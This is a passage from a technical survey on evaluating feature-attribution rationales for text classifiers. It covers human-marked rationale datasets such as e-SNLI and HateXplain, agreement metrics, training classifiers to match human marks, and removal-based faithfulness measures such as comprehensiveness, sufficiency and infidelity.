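A neutral pair often gets its label because the premise leaves something out. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a dark-haired woman standing behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The pair is neutral because the premise doesn't state that the woman is the child's mother, and it contains no phrase to highlight for that missing fact.

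Camburu and colleagues gave e-SNLI's annotators different rules for each label. For entailment, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise, and for contradiction at least one word in each text. For neutral pairs, they had to mark at least one word in the hypothesis and could not mark any in the premise. This restriction was meant to stress that extra details can make a pair neutral only if they are in the hypothesis. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), annotators easily got this wrong and focused on premise details that the hypothesis left out.

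The rule keeps the marks consistent but makes them incomplete explanations. "Mother" is unsupported only in comparison with "woman", yet a method that highlights both words loses precision against the human marks. Poor agreement on neutral pairs can therefore come from the annotation rule. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) avoids the problem by using only the highlights for entailment and contradiction, but this leaves neutral pairs, a third of the task, untested.

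Ray Choudhury and colleagues found a fuller way to mark neutral pairs in SpanEx, the dataset that provided the human links for Sun and colleagues' study. Three annotators saw each of 7,071 SNLI and FEVER examples with its correct label, linked phrases across the texts and named the relation. A contradiction needs at least one pair of opposites. A neutral example needs one of two things:

- a hypothesis phrase that is more specific than its partner in the premise, such as "mother" for "woman"
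- a hypothesis phrase with no partner, which they call a dangler, such as an invented purpose

They then deleted the marked phrases and measured the effect per deleted token on six BERT and RoBERTa models. On neutral SNLI examples, the more specific phrases and their partners had the largest effect among short spans, and danglers also had more effect than random phrases. The models thus responded to both kinds of evidence that people used. A method that outputs only pairs can't represent a dangler, so a rationale for a neutral decision should allow unmatched phrases.

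### Deciding from facts in the premise

Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, built the rationale into the decision. Their model, JEDI, uses DeBERTa, a newer encoder, and works in four steps:

1. The encoder reads both texts, and a classifier makes an overall judgement. If it is neutral, the model outputs that label and stops.
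2. Otherwise, the model finds tokens in the premise that probably begin a fact, matches them with possible end tokens, and keeps the likely spans.
3. It classifies each span as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or neither.
4. It outputs contradiction only if the overall judgement is contradiction and at least one span agrees. The same rule applies to entailment, and everything else becomes neutral.

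To train this model, Popovič and Färber marked premises automatically. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-32B both texts and the correct label, and asked it to mark the premise spans that justified the label. Its marks had a 69% overlap with manual ones, measured as the text marked by both divided by the text marked by either. The full collection has about a million examples from eight benchmarks. For the other facts in a premise, they took statements that a language model had written for an earlier project and used a token classifier to locate the matching spans.

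The baselines for JEDI include two earlier systems, FGLR, which uses a language model to list the premise's facts, and SLR-NLI, which judges phrases of the hypothesis. Another baseline labels each premise token and predicts contradiction if any token is labelled contradictory. The table shows accuracy on ANLI, a difficult entailment benchmark, and HANS, which tests for shortcuts such as assuming that one text entails another because they share the same words.

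| Model (large version) | Unit it can point to | ANLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeBERTa | none | 68.1% | 79.1% |
| JEDI with whole sentences | premise sentence | 67.9% | 83.1% |
| FGLR | generated fact | 67.7% | not reported |
| Token classifier | premise token | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| JEDI | premise span | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| SLR-NLI | hypothesis phrase | 64.1% | not reported |

JEDI scores 2.5 points lower on ANLI than the ordinary classifier. The token classifier does just as well there, but on HANS it scores below the 50% expected from guessing, so being able to trace a decision to particular words does not protect against shortcuts. Whole sentences gave better accuracy than spans on both tests, so they are a sensible choice when a coarser rationale is enough.

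Popovič and Färber call the predictions faithfully interpretable because each entailment or contradiction depends on a span that the model can show. This guarantee is weaker than that of a select-then-predict model, since the encoder has mixed information from both texts into each span's vector. A negation in the hypothesis could still cause the model to label a premise span as contradictory. The model also relies heavily on its overall judgement, and removing it cut ANLI accuracy to 59.7%. When that judgement is neutral, JEDI returns no span, and it never marks the hypothesis, where the unsupported detail would be.

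## Comparing a rationale with what people marked

The most common test of a rationale compares it with the words people marked as the reason for the label. The score measures plausibility, and its meaning depends on who marked the words and what instructions they had.

### The annotated datasets

DeYoung and colleagues converted seven annotated datasets to one format for ERASER. The table lists them with HateXplain, a separate collection of social media posts. The shares cover the training texts, except for HateXplain, where they cover hateful and offensive posts.

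| Dataset | Task | Examples | Unit marked | Share marked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | effect of a treatment in a clinical trial | 9,889 | passages | 1.3% | not measured |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia | 10,661 | passages | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 2,000 | phrases | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | whether evidence supports a claim | 110,190 | sentences | 20.0% | 0.85 |
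| MultiRC | whether an answer about a text is right | 32,091 | sentences | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | multiple-choice common-sense questions | 10,917 | words and phrases | 26.6% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | entailment | 568,939 | words | 27.3% | 0.74 |
| HateXplain | hateful, offensive or normal | 20,148 | words and phrases | about 23% | 0.49 |

Agreement for the ERASER datasets is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

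If two people agree on 90% of words and would agree on 70% by chance, kappa is 0.67. The HateXplain figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

Some of the ERASER figures probably overstate how well two independent annotators agree. For e-SNLI, Movie Reviews and BoolQ, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own marks. The high figure for FEVER comes from only 24 documents.

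In *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), three crowd workers labeled each post. If the majority called it hateful or offensive, two or three people, not always the ones who had chosen that label, highlighted the words that could justify it. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report agreement (alpha) of 0.49 for the highlights and 0.42 for the labels, so people disagreed about both.

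Some classes have no usable marks. Annotators highlighted nothing in HateXplain's normal posts, so a rationale for "normal" can't be compared with anything. In a dataset of positive, negative and neutral tweets, annotators marked the words that carry the sentiment, but for neutral tweets they usually marked the whole text. For this reason, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) left the neutral class out of the main experiments in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*.

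Agreement also depends on how closely the organisers guide the annotators. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech dataset, initial agreement was between 61% and 80%. Extra guidance sessions and a second round of annotation raised it. After such guidance, annotators may agree because they learned the same rules, and other readers may still find different words convincing.

### Agreement measures

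In the example review "A dull film with wooden acting", people marked "dull" and "wooden". A method ranks the words "dull", "acting", "film", "wooden", "with", "A", so the marked words are first and fourth.

**Token F1** needs a fixed selection of words. Precision P is the share of selected words that people marked, recall R is the share of marked words that the method selected, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

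The top two words, "dull" and "acting", include one of the two marked words. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so token F1 is 0.5.

**Span-overlap F1**, or IOU F1, counts matching phrases. For each pair of phrases, it divides the number of words they share by the number of words in either. DeYoung and colleagues count a match if this ratio exceeds 0.5. If a method selects "A dull film", the ratio with "dull" is 1/3, so span-overlap F1 is 0, while token F1 is 0.4.

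Span-overlap F1 and token F1 can rank methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' select-then-predict model on Movie Reviews with and without human marks. Training with the marks raised span-overlap F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285.

**Average precision**, which Sun and colleagues used for entailment rationales, scores the whole ranking, so it needs no cutoff. If the two marked words are ranked first and fourth, it is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Mean average precision averages this score over all texts.

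The **area under the precision-recall curve** (AUPRC) is closely related. The curve plots precision against recall as the cutoff moves down the ranking. Drawing it in steps gives an area of 0.75 again, while joining the points with straight lines gives 0.71.

All these scores should be compared with chance. A random ranking of the six words has an expected average precision of 0.53, and its top two words have an expected token F1 of 0.33. In ERASER, random importance scores give an AUPRC of 0.014 on Evidence Inference, 0.357 on e-SNLI and 0.594 on CoS-E. LIME has a higher AUPRC on CoS-E (0.544) than on e-SNLI (0.513), but it is worse than chance on CoS-E and better than chance on e-SNLI.

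### What distorts the score

Annotators often mark enough words to justify the label and then stop. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) notes that the original Movie Reviews annotators were not told to find all the evidence. They marked 7.5% of the text in the validation reviews. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for complete marks on 50 reviews, the share was 19.1%. If those shares applied to the same review, a method that found all the evidence would have a precision of 0.39 and a token F1 of 0.56 against the original marks. But complete marking is slow. Medical professionals took an average of 31 minutes per clinical trial article.

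The e-SNLI instructions had a similar effect. According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), annotators had to focus on parts of the premise that the hypothesis did not repeat. For neutral and contradictory pairs, an explanation needed only one relevant element to pass. A classifier may need the word "man" in both texts to tell that they describe the same person, but the instructions discouraged annotators from marking such words.

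Annotation styles also differ between datasets and between classes. In e-SNLI, people marked close to 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs but only 16% in neutral pairs. Suppose a method selects 7 words from a 25-word neutral pair in which people marked 4. Even if the 7 include all 4, token F1 is only 0.73. Differences in annotation style are also why a method that selects whole sentences does well on FEVER and badly on e-SNLI.

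When several people mark a text, researchers also have to merge their marks. A majority vote keeps the words that most of them marked, while a union keeps every word that anyone marked. Muscato and colleagues trained the same type of Portuguese hate-speech classifier with marks merged each way. Span-overlap F1 was 0.716 with the majority vote and 0.321 with the union.

People mark whole words but classifiers read word pieces, so recall depends on which unit is counted. Suppose a person marks "stick" and "empty-handed", BERT splits the second into three pieces, and a method selects "stick" and "empty". Recall is 1 if a word counts as found when any of its pieces is selected, but 0.5 if pieces are counted, because the method found two of the four. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) point out in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that this also complicates comparisons between classifiers,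 because their tokenisers split words differently. Converting all scores to whole words before comparing them avoids most of the problem.

The classifier itself distorts this comparison the most. If it relies on a shortcut such as the word "away", or predicts the wrong label, a faithful rationale should differ from what people marked. Low agreement can therefore mean either a poor explanation method or a poor classifier.

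A classifier may need more than the words people marked to make its prediction, even when that prediction is correct. Carton and colleagues give an entailment pair in which a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. People marked only those two words. When RoBERTa received only the marked words, the probability of its original prediction fell by 0.998. An explanation method that chose exactly the words people marked would fail this test of sufficiency, though the two-word input is also unlike anything in the training data.

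In ERASER's results, the method that agrees best with people is not always the most faithful, so high agreement on one dataset doesn't show that a method is faithful. On Movie Reviews, attention agreed with people more than LIME did, with an AUPRC of 0.417 compared with 0.280. But removing LIME's top words lowered the predicted probability by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention's. On e-SNLI, LIME did better on both measures.

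### Training a classifier to agree with people

Human marks can also serve as training data. A common approach, called explanation regularisation, adds a second term to the training objective:

loss = classification error + λ × (difference between attribution and human marks)

Training can reduce the second term either by making the classifier rely on the marked words or by changing only the part of the network that the attribution method uses. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, distinguished these outcomes by applying other attribution methods to the trained classifiers.

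The model is a version of RoBERTa trained on film-review sentences from SST. A simple rule converted sentiment labels that people had given to phrases into the human rationales. The table shows how well the model's rationales agree with these, as an AUC score (50 is chance), and the model's classification F1 on the SST test set. For the last two rows, training had to bring the difference between the model's rationales and the human ones close to its minimum.

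| What training matched to the marks | Attention | Gradient times input | DecompX | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.6 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 94.4 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 |
| Attention rollout, enforced | 63.2 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 91.1 |
| Gradient times input, enforced | 63.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 |

Training top-layer attention to match the words people marked more than doubled its agreement with them but left the other two methods' scores unchanged. The classifier apparently still used much the same words as before, so its attention looked more convincing without becoming more faithful. Enforcing agreement through a method that covers all the layers raised the other methods' scores too, which suggests that the classifier changed which words it used. This training also made the classifier less accurate. On longer film reviews from another source, enforcing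 agreement for gradient times input cut classification F1 from 91.0 to 75.8.

These results are a reason for caution about *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025), which trained a single attention head in the eighth layer of BERT to match HateXplain's marks. Span-overlap F1 was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT attention, and the classifier's accuracy barely changed. But AUPRC was slightly lower, 0.753 compared with 0.778, so the trained head did not rank the marked words better overall.

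The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. The trained head had slightly worse comprehensiveness than ordinary attention (0.417 compared with 0.447) but better sufficiency (−0.013 compared with 0.057). The Portuguese results are less favourable to the trained attention, which had a higher token F1 than LIME with the same encoder (0.745 compared with 0.670) but only half its comprehensiveness (0.454 compared with 0.909). The LIME figures come from an earlier study, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. Eilertsen and colleagues' main comparison applies no second attribution method to the trained classifier, so it cannot rule out the effect that Ferreira and colleagues found.

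Resck and colleagues trained the classifier to give the correct class a high score when given only the human rationale, and a lower score when given random words from the same text. They varied the weight of this goal against ordinary accuracy. They did not train the explanations directly but produced them afterwards with LIME. The table shows changes in percentage points for DistilBERT, at settings the researchers chose by hand as good compromises.

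| Dataset | Accuracy | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain (hateful or normal) | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| Movie Reviews | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| Tweet sentiment | +0.09 | +1.32 |

These gains are small. A simpler classifier based on word counts gained 7 points of AUPRC on HateXplain but lost more than 9 points of accuracy, so how much accuracy is lost when rationales agree better with what people marked depends heavily on the classifier.

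With DistilBERT on HateXplain, sufficiency improved by 0.25 and comprehensiveness worsened by 0.03. The improvement is weak evidence of greater faithfulness, because training on rationales alone exposes the classifier to short fragments. Its predictions on them should therefore hold up better regardless of what LIME highlights.

Faithfulness and agreement can improve together if training rewards both. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) jointly trained a word selector and a classifier with different goals. The scores below use the same relative 0-to-1 scale as the UNIREX comparison.

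| Training goal besides accuracy | Faithfulness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Faithfulness | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.99 |

Training for faithfulness alone gave the most faithful rationales, but they agreed poorly with what people marked. Adding human marks raised agreement sharply and lowered faithfulness slightly. Like UNIREX, this approach cannot explain a classifier already in use.

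### Whether human marks improve predictions

Kamp and colleagues asked whether human rationales help a classifier learn, and whether the rationales' sufficiency predicts the benefit. They trained four models, BERT, ModernBERT and two small decoders, to match their last-layer attention to human marks on 14 tasks. Average performance rose on only six to eight tasks per model. The clearest success was BERT's detection of arguments on unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. These gains are in classification performance, so they do not show that the models' explanations became more faithful.

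Training on the words people marked was expected to help most when those words had high sufficiency, meaning that they alone were nearly enough for a prediction. For BERT, the correlation across six tasks was in the expected direction but far from statistically significant (p = 0.33), and the other models showed at most weak correlations. Sufficiency was therefore not a reliable guide to which marks were worth using in training.

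For individual texts, the result seemed to go the other way, with predictions generally more accurate where removing the unmarked words caused a large drop in probability. At least part of this pattern follows from how Kamp and colleagues calculated sufficiency. They measured the drop for the correct label, whose probability can fall far only if it was high to begin with.

Training on every word that any HateXplain annotator had marked mostly worked better than training on only the words that all of them had marked. The words that only some annotators marked apparently contained useful evidence.

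## Testing faithfulness by removing words

A rationale can match the words people marked even if the classifier ignored those words. Removal tests check whether the classifier relied on them by removing words from the text and running it again. If it did, its output should change when those words are removed and stay much the same when only they remain. Measures based on this idea differ in which words are removed, which response earns a high score and how the results are combined. Which of two rationales scores better can therefore depend on the measure.

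### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two most common measures for ERASER. Let f be the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full text x, and let R be the rationale:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the rationale. Low sufficiency means the rationale alone nearly reproduces the prediction. Both measures use the classifier's confidence in the class it predicted for the full text, even if that class is wrong or the shortened text gets a different label. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the rationale makes the classifier more confident in that class, and sufficiency is negative when keeping only the rationale does.

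The toy detector of negative reviews, min(1, 0.8a + 0.6b) + 0.1c, gives the full text a score of 1.1, which can be used in place of the probability.

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" (a) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "boring" (b) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| "plot" (c) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| "dreadful" and "boring" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

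"Plot", the word selected by the plain gradient, is the worst single word on both measures. Longer rationales have an advantage (see the last row), and using the whole text as the rationale would give a perfect sufficiency of 0, so comparisons are fair only between rationales of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues set the rationale length for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales.

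Occlusion also has an advantage when the test removes words in the same way as occlusion does. The comprehensiveness of a one-word rationale is then, by definition, that word's occlusion score, so no other method can find a single word that scores higher.

Papers differ on whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better, so it helps to check before comparing their figures. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) subtracts the drop from 1, so higher is better. In this version, before the result is rescaled, "dreadful" would score 0.7 and "plot" would score 0. If a paper is unclear, readers can apply its formula with the whole text as the rationale, which gives 0 in the original version and 1 in the reversed one.

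Papers also remove words in different ways. DeYoung and colleagues delete them, which shortens the text and puts words side by side that were apart. Atanasova and colleagues replace each one with a mask token, which keeps the other words in their positions. Deleting "not" from "The plot is not dreadful" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while masking it shows that a word is missing. The classifier may respond differently to each method, and both can produce out-of-distribution inputs.

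### Scoring a whole ranking

A single cutoff ignores the order of the words on either side of it. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes words in ranked order and averages the drops:

AOPC = (1/K) × sum over k = 1 to K of [f(x) − f(x without the top k words)]

In the toy classifier, removing the words in the order a, b, c gives drops of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.1, so AOPC is 0.833. Removing them in the order c, a, b gives drops of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1, so AOPC is 0.567. The last drop is the same for every order because no words are left by then.

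Removing words one at a time is slow for long texts, so DeYoung and colleagues remove the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They average sufficiency over the same five percentages. In a 20-word sentence, 1% is a fifth of a word, so whether the first step removes anything depends on rounding.

DeYoung and colleagues' formula also counts the starting point, where the drop is always zero, which would lower the toy values to 0.625 and 0.425. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, average over the five lengths only, so the same drops give figures 20% higher. Both formulas rank methods in the same order, but their numbers are not comparable.

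Atanasova and colleagues measure faithfulness over a whole dataset. They mask 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens in every text, starting with the highest-scoring, and calculate the classifier's F1 at each step. Their score is the area under the curve of F1 against the percentage masked. A faithful ranking makes F1 fall early, so a smaller area is better. If F1 falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 over the whole range, the area is 60, but if it falls steadily to 0.3 by the time 20% of the tokens are masked and then stays there, the area is 36. The formula in the paper uses the fall in performance, which would make a larger area better, but the results table treats lower scores as better.

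This measure depends on the correct labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using those in tests of faithfulness. Suppose a classifier wrongly calls a review negative because of the word "dreadful". Masking that word may correct the mistake and raise F1, so a method that rightly ranked "dreadful" first would get a worse score. The area also describes a method's average performance on a dataset, so it can't show whether the rationale for one decision is faithful.

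### Waiting for the label to change

Decision-flip measures record when the predicted label changes and ignore smaller movements in the probability. Chan, Kong and Liang describe two:

- The single-token version, from a 2021 paper by Chrysostomou and Aletras, gives 1 if removing the top-ranked token changes the label and 0 if it doesn't.
- The fraction-of-tokens version, from Serrano and Smith (2019), removes tokens in ranked order and reports the share removed when the label first changes. Lower is better, and the score is 1 if the label never changes.

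With the 0.5 threshold used earlier, removing any one word doesn't flip the toy detector's label, so every ranking scores 0 on the single-token version. On the fraction-of-tokens version, removing words in the order a, b, c flips the label after two of the three words, for a score of 0.67, while the order c, a, b takes all three and scores 1. The order b, a, c also scores 0.67, so the measure doesn't show whether a method ranked the two strong words correctly.

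The result also depends on how the classifier treats a blank text. If it labels a blank text "negative", a negative review may keep its label no matter how well the method ranked the words. Chan, Kong and Liang give this as one reason decision flips are less informative than changes in probability.

### Testing the size of the scores

All the measures so far use only the ranking of the words by score. Scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 get the same result as 0.4, 0.3 and 0, although they assign different importance to the second word. Correspondence measures test whether the scores predict how much the output will change when words are removed.

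Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, call their measure infidelity. It perturbs the input at random and averages the squared error of the prediction:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of scores and I is the perturbation, the amount subtracted from each part of the input. The product φ · I is the drop that the scores predict, and the part in square brackets is the actual drop. Lower values of the measure are better.

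Infidelity measures different things depending on which perturbations are used. The table compares three methods on the toy classifier, where each input is 1 when its word is present.

| Perturbation | Plain gradient (0, 0, 0.1) | Occlusion (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | Shapley values (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny random noise on every word (standard deviation 0.01) | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
| Remove one random word | 0.067 | 0 | 0.027 |
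| Remove a random set of one to three words | 0.343 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

Each method does best on a different kind of perturbation. The plain gradient perfectly predicts the effect of tiny changes, occlusion does the same for the removal of a single word, and Shapley values do best when several words can be removed together. Sarpong and Commey show more generally that, for any fixed choice of perturbations, a least-squares fit yields the scores with the lowest infidelity. Low infidelity may therefore only mean that the method and the test use similar perturbations.

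Infidelity also requires scores in the same units as the output. The L2 norm of a gradient may rank words well, but it doesn't predict how much the probability drops when a word is removed, so its infidelity means little.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) proposed faithfulness correlation, which tests whether removing sets of words with higher total scores causes larger drops in the model's output. The procedure draws random sets of n words, replaces each set with a baseline, and calculates the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of the set's scores. The scores don't need to be in the same units as the output, because multiplying them all by ten doesn't change the correlation.

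The results also depend on how many words the test removes at a time. In the toy classifier, removing one word at a time gives occlusion a correlation of 1, Shapley values 0.95 and the plain gradient −0.76. Removing two at a time gives Shapley values 0.99 and occlusion 0.91.

Chan, Kong and Liang tested two related measures. The first is faithfulness correlation with n = 1, which correlates each word's score with the drop in class probability when only that word is removed. The second, monotonicity, adds words to an empty text from least to most important and correlates each word's score with the class probability after that word is added.

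### When the measures disagree

In the toy classifier, comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree that "dreadful" is a better rationale than "plot". A small change to the classifier makes them disagree:

score = 0.6 × (a or b) + 0.4c

The first term is 0.6 if a, b or both are present, and the full text scores 1.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
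| a | 0 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Removing a doesn't change the score, because b supplies the same evidence. Removing c lowers it by 0.4, because no other word replaces c, so the rationale {c} does better on comprehensiveness. But {a} does better on sufficiency, because a alone keeps more of the score than c alone. Both results are valid, since comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing a word from the full text and sufficiency measures how much of the score the word supports by itself.

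Real classifiers produce such reversals too. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, plain gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five of them, by 0.009 to 0.015. Those gaps are small, so the safer conclusion is that a clear lead on one measure need not carry over to the other.

Chan, Kong and Liang found a sharper conflict between the measures when they compared four explanations of a CNN's prediction for a single film-review sentence, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked first on the fraction-of-tokens measure and last on sufficiency, while occlusion's ranks were the reverse.

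### Choosing a measure by what the explanation claims

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same output. Their example has four inputs and a score that never falls when an input is added, so the measures can conflict even on a well-behaved model. They then break each measure down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response to reward, and how to combine the results.

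| Measure | Altered inputs | Response it rewards | How it combines results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | large drop | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | everything else removed | small drop | one comparison |
| AOPC | top-ranked parts removed in growing numbers | large drops | mean |
| Infidelity | random perturbations | drop close to the predicted one | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of a fixed size removed | larger drops for sets with higher total scores | correlation |

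Three more measures fit the same scheme. An insertion curve tracks how the class score recovers as parts are restored to an uninformative input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. Faster recovery indicates a better explanation. The other two measures involve adding noise, either to the most important features, where the output should change, or to all the others, where it should not.

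Shanklin and colleagues argue that these choices remain unsettled because faithfulness is a form of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of highlighted words can mean that the prediction depended on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words were enough for it, which sufficiency tests. A list of scores can be a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking, or just a way to select the top few words. Whoever chooses a measure should therefore first decide which claim the explanation represents, and justify that decision by how people will use the explanation.

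Sufficiency can reveal shortcuts that comprehensiveness misses. Suppose the word "away" alone is enough to make an entailment model predict "contradiction", but the text also contains "empty-handed", which has the same effect. Removing "away" then doesn't change the prediction, so a developer who relies on comprehensiveness will miss the shortcut. Sufficiency reveals it because the model still predicts "contradiction" when given only "away". A user who wants to know which words to change to get a different decision needs comprehensiveness.

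Shanklin and colleagues focus mainly on credit. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting those reasons with Shapley values. The method divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history, then selects the factors with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors get 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use figure alone would remove 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a mistake, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason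 to check it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports using a reference profile close to the approval threshold, but does not settle how to treat factors that act together.

The removal measures also give conflicting results for this notice. Missed payments and inquiries, the two factors it names, have the best sufficiency of any pair, because alone they keep 5.5 of the 9.5 points. But missed payments and heavy credit use have better comprehensiveness, because removing them cuts the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for the named pair.

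### Whether the disagreement is measurement error

Another view, taken by Chan, Kong and Liang, is that some measures are less accurate than others, so researchers should find the best ones and drop the rest. For each of three datasets and two classifiers, they formed 8,000 pairs of explanations. Each pair contained one explanation from LIME, occlusion, plain gradients or integrated gradients, and one made of random scores. A measure's diagnosticity, as they define it, is the share of pairs in which it rates the real explanation as better.

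| Measure | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single removals | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip, single token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are accurate by this test and need little computation. The single-token flip scores far below chance, mainly because it produces ties. If removing each explanation's top token leaves the label unchanged, the two explanations tie, and the test counts a tie as a failure.

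The test shows whether a measure can detect an explanation unrelated to the model, which is a minimum requirement. It doesn't show whether the measure can rank two real methods. It also assumes that a real method's scores are nearly always more faithful than random ones. This is doubtful for one of the versions included, gradients reduced with a mean. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends the test to written explanations and edits the models to separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

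Diagnosticity also varies with the set-up. Zhao and Aletras ran a similar test with rescaled versions of the two recommended measures and got only 39% for comprehensiveness and 35% for sufficiency, perhaps partly because they set negative drops to zero, which creates more ties. The figures rose to 53% and 46% when they blanked out parts of each token's embedding in proportion to its score, instead of removing whole tokens.

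Sarpong and Commey cite further evidence of unreliability from Tomsett and colleagues, who found that some measures depend strongly on settings that their inventors had not documented. They also found that the method that ranks first on one measure often ranks last on another. Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree.

But measurement error can't fully explain why the measures disagree. The toy classifiers have no randomness and no unfamiliar inputs, and every score is exact, yet comprehensiveness and sufficiency still give their highest scores to different rationales. Shanklin and colleagues make the same point more generally. Their scheme reproduces each measure's rankings exactly, so the measures differ in what they define, not in how well they estimate a shared quantity. They accept that some choices, such as what replaces a removed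 word, could be a matter of measurement once the claim is settled. Diagnosticity can help with such choices, for example between deleting and masking words, but it can't show whether a rationale should be necessary for the prediction or enough for it.

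## How removal tests mislead and what repairs them

Removal tests have three known faults. A class score may fall because the shortened text is broken, regardless of which words were removed. A classifier can treat shortened texts in a way that gives any rationale a high test score. The best possible test score also differs between classifiers, so 0.25 may be nearly perfect for one and poor for another. There are repairs for all three faults, but some involve testing a different classifier from the one that needed explaining.

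### When the text itself is broken

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the first fault can be, using photographs. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

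Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unfamiliar inputs for a different reason. A lower score on a cut text is how the trained classifier behaves, they argue, so its cause is not in doubt, but that behaviour may not come from the training data. Suppose BERT learns the sentiment of single words, and an explanation compares its output for each word with its output for the mask token. Fine-tuning never included the mask, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting point and the training settings. That output then affects every explanation and every comprehensiveness score, although readers expect a rationale to reflect what the classifier learned from data.

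Some ways of removing words reduce a classifier's accuracy less than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on film-review sentences, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared five removal methods. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or blocked all attention to them. It was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token, and up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues take lower accuracy as a sign of less familiar inputs, but filling the gaps may also lower accuracy because a fluent guess can change what the text says.

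### Retraining after removal

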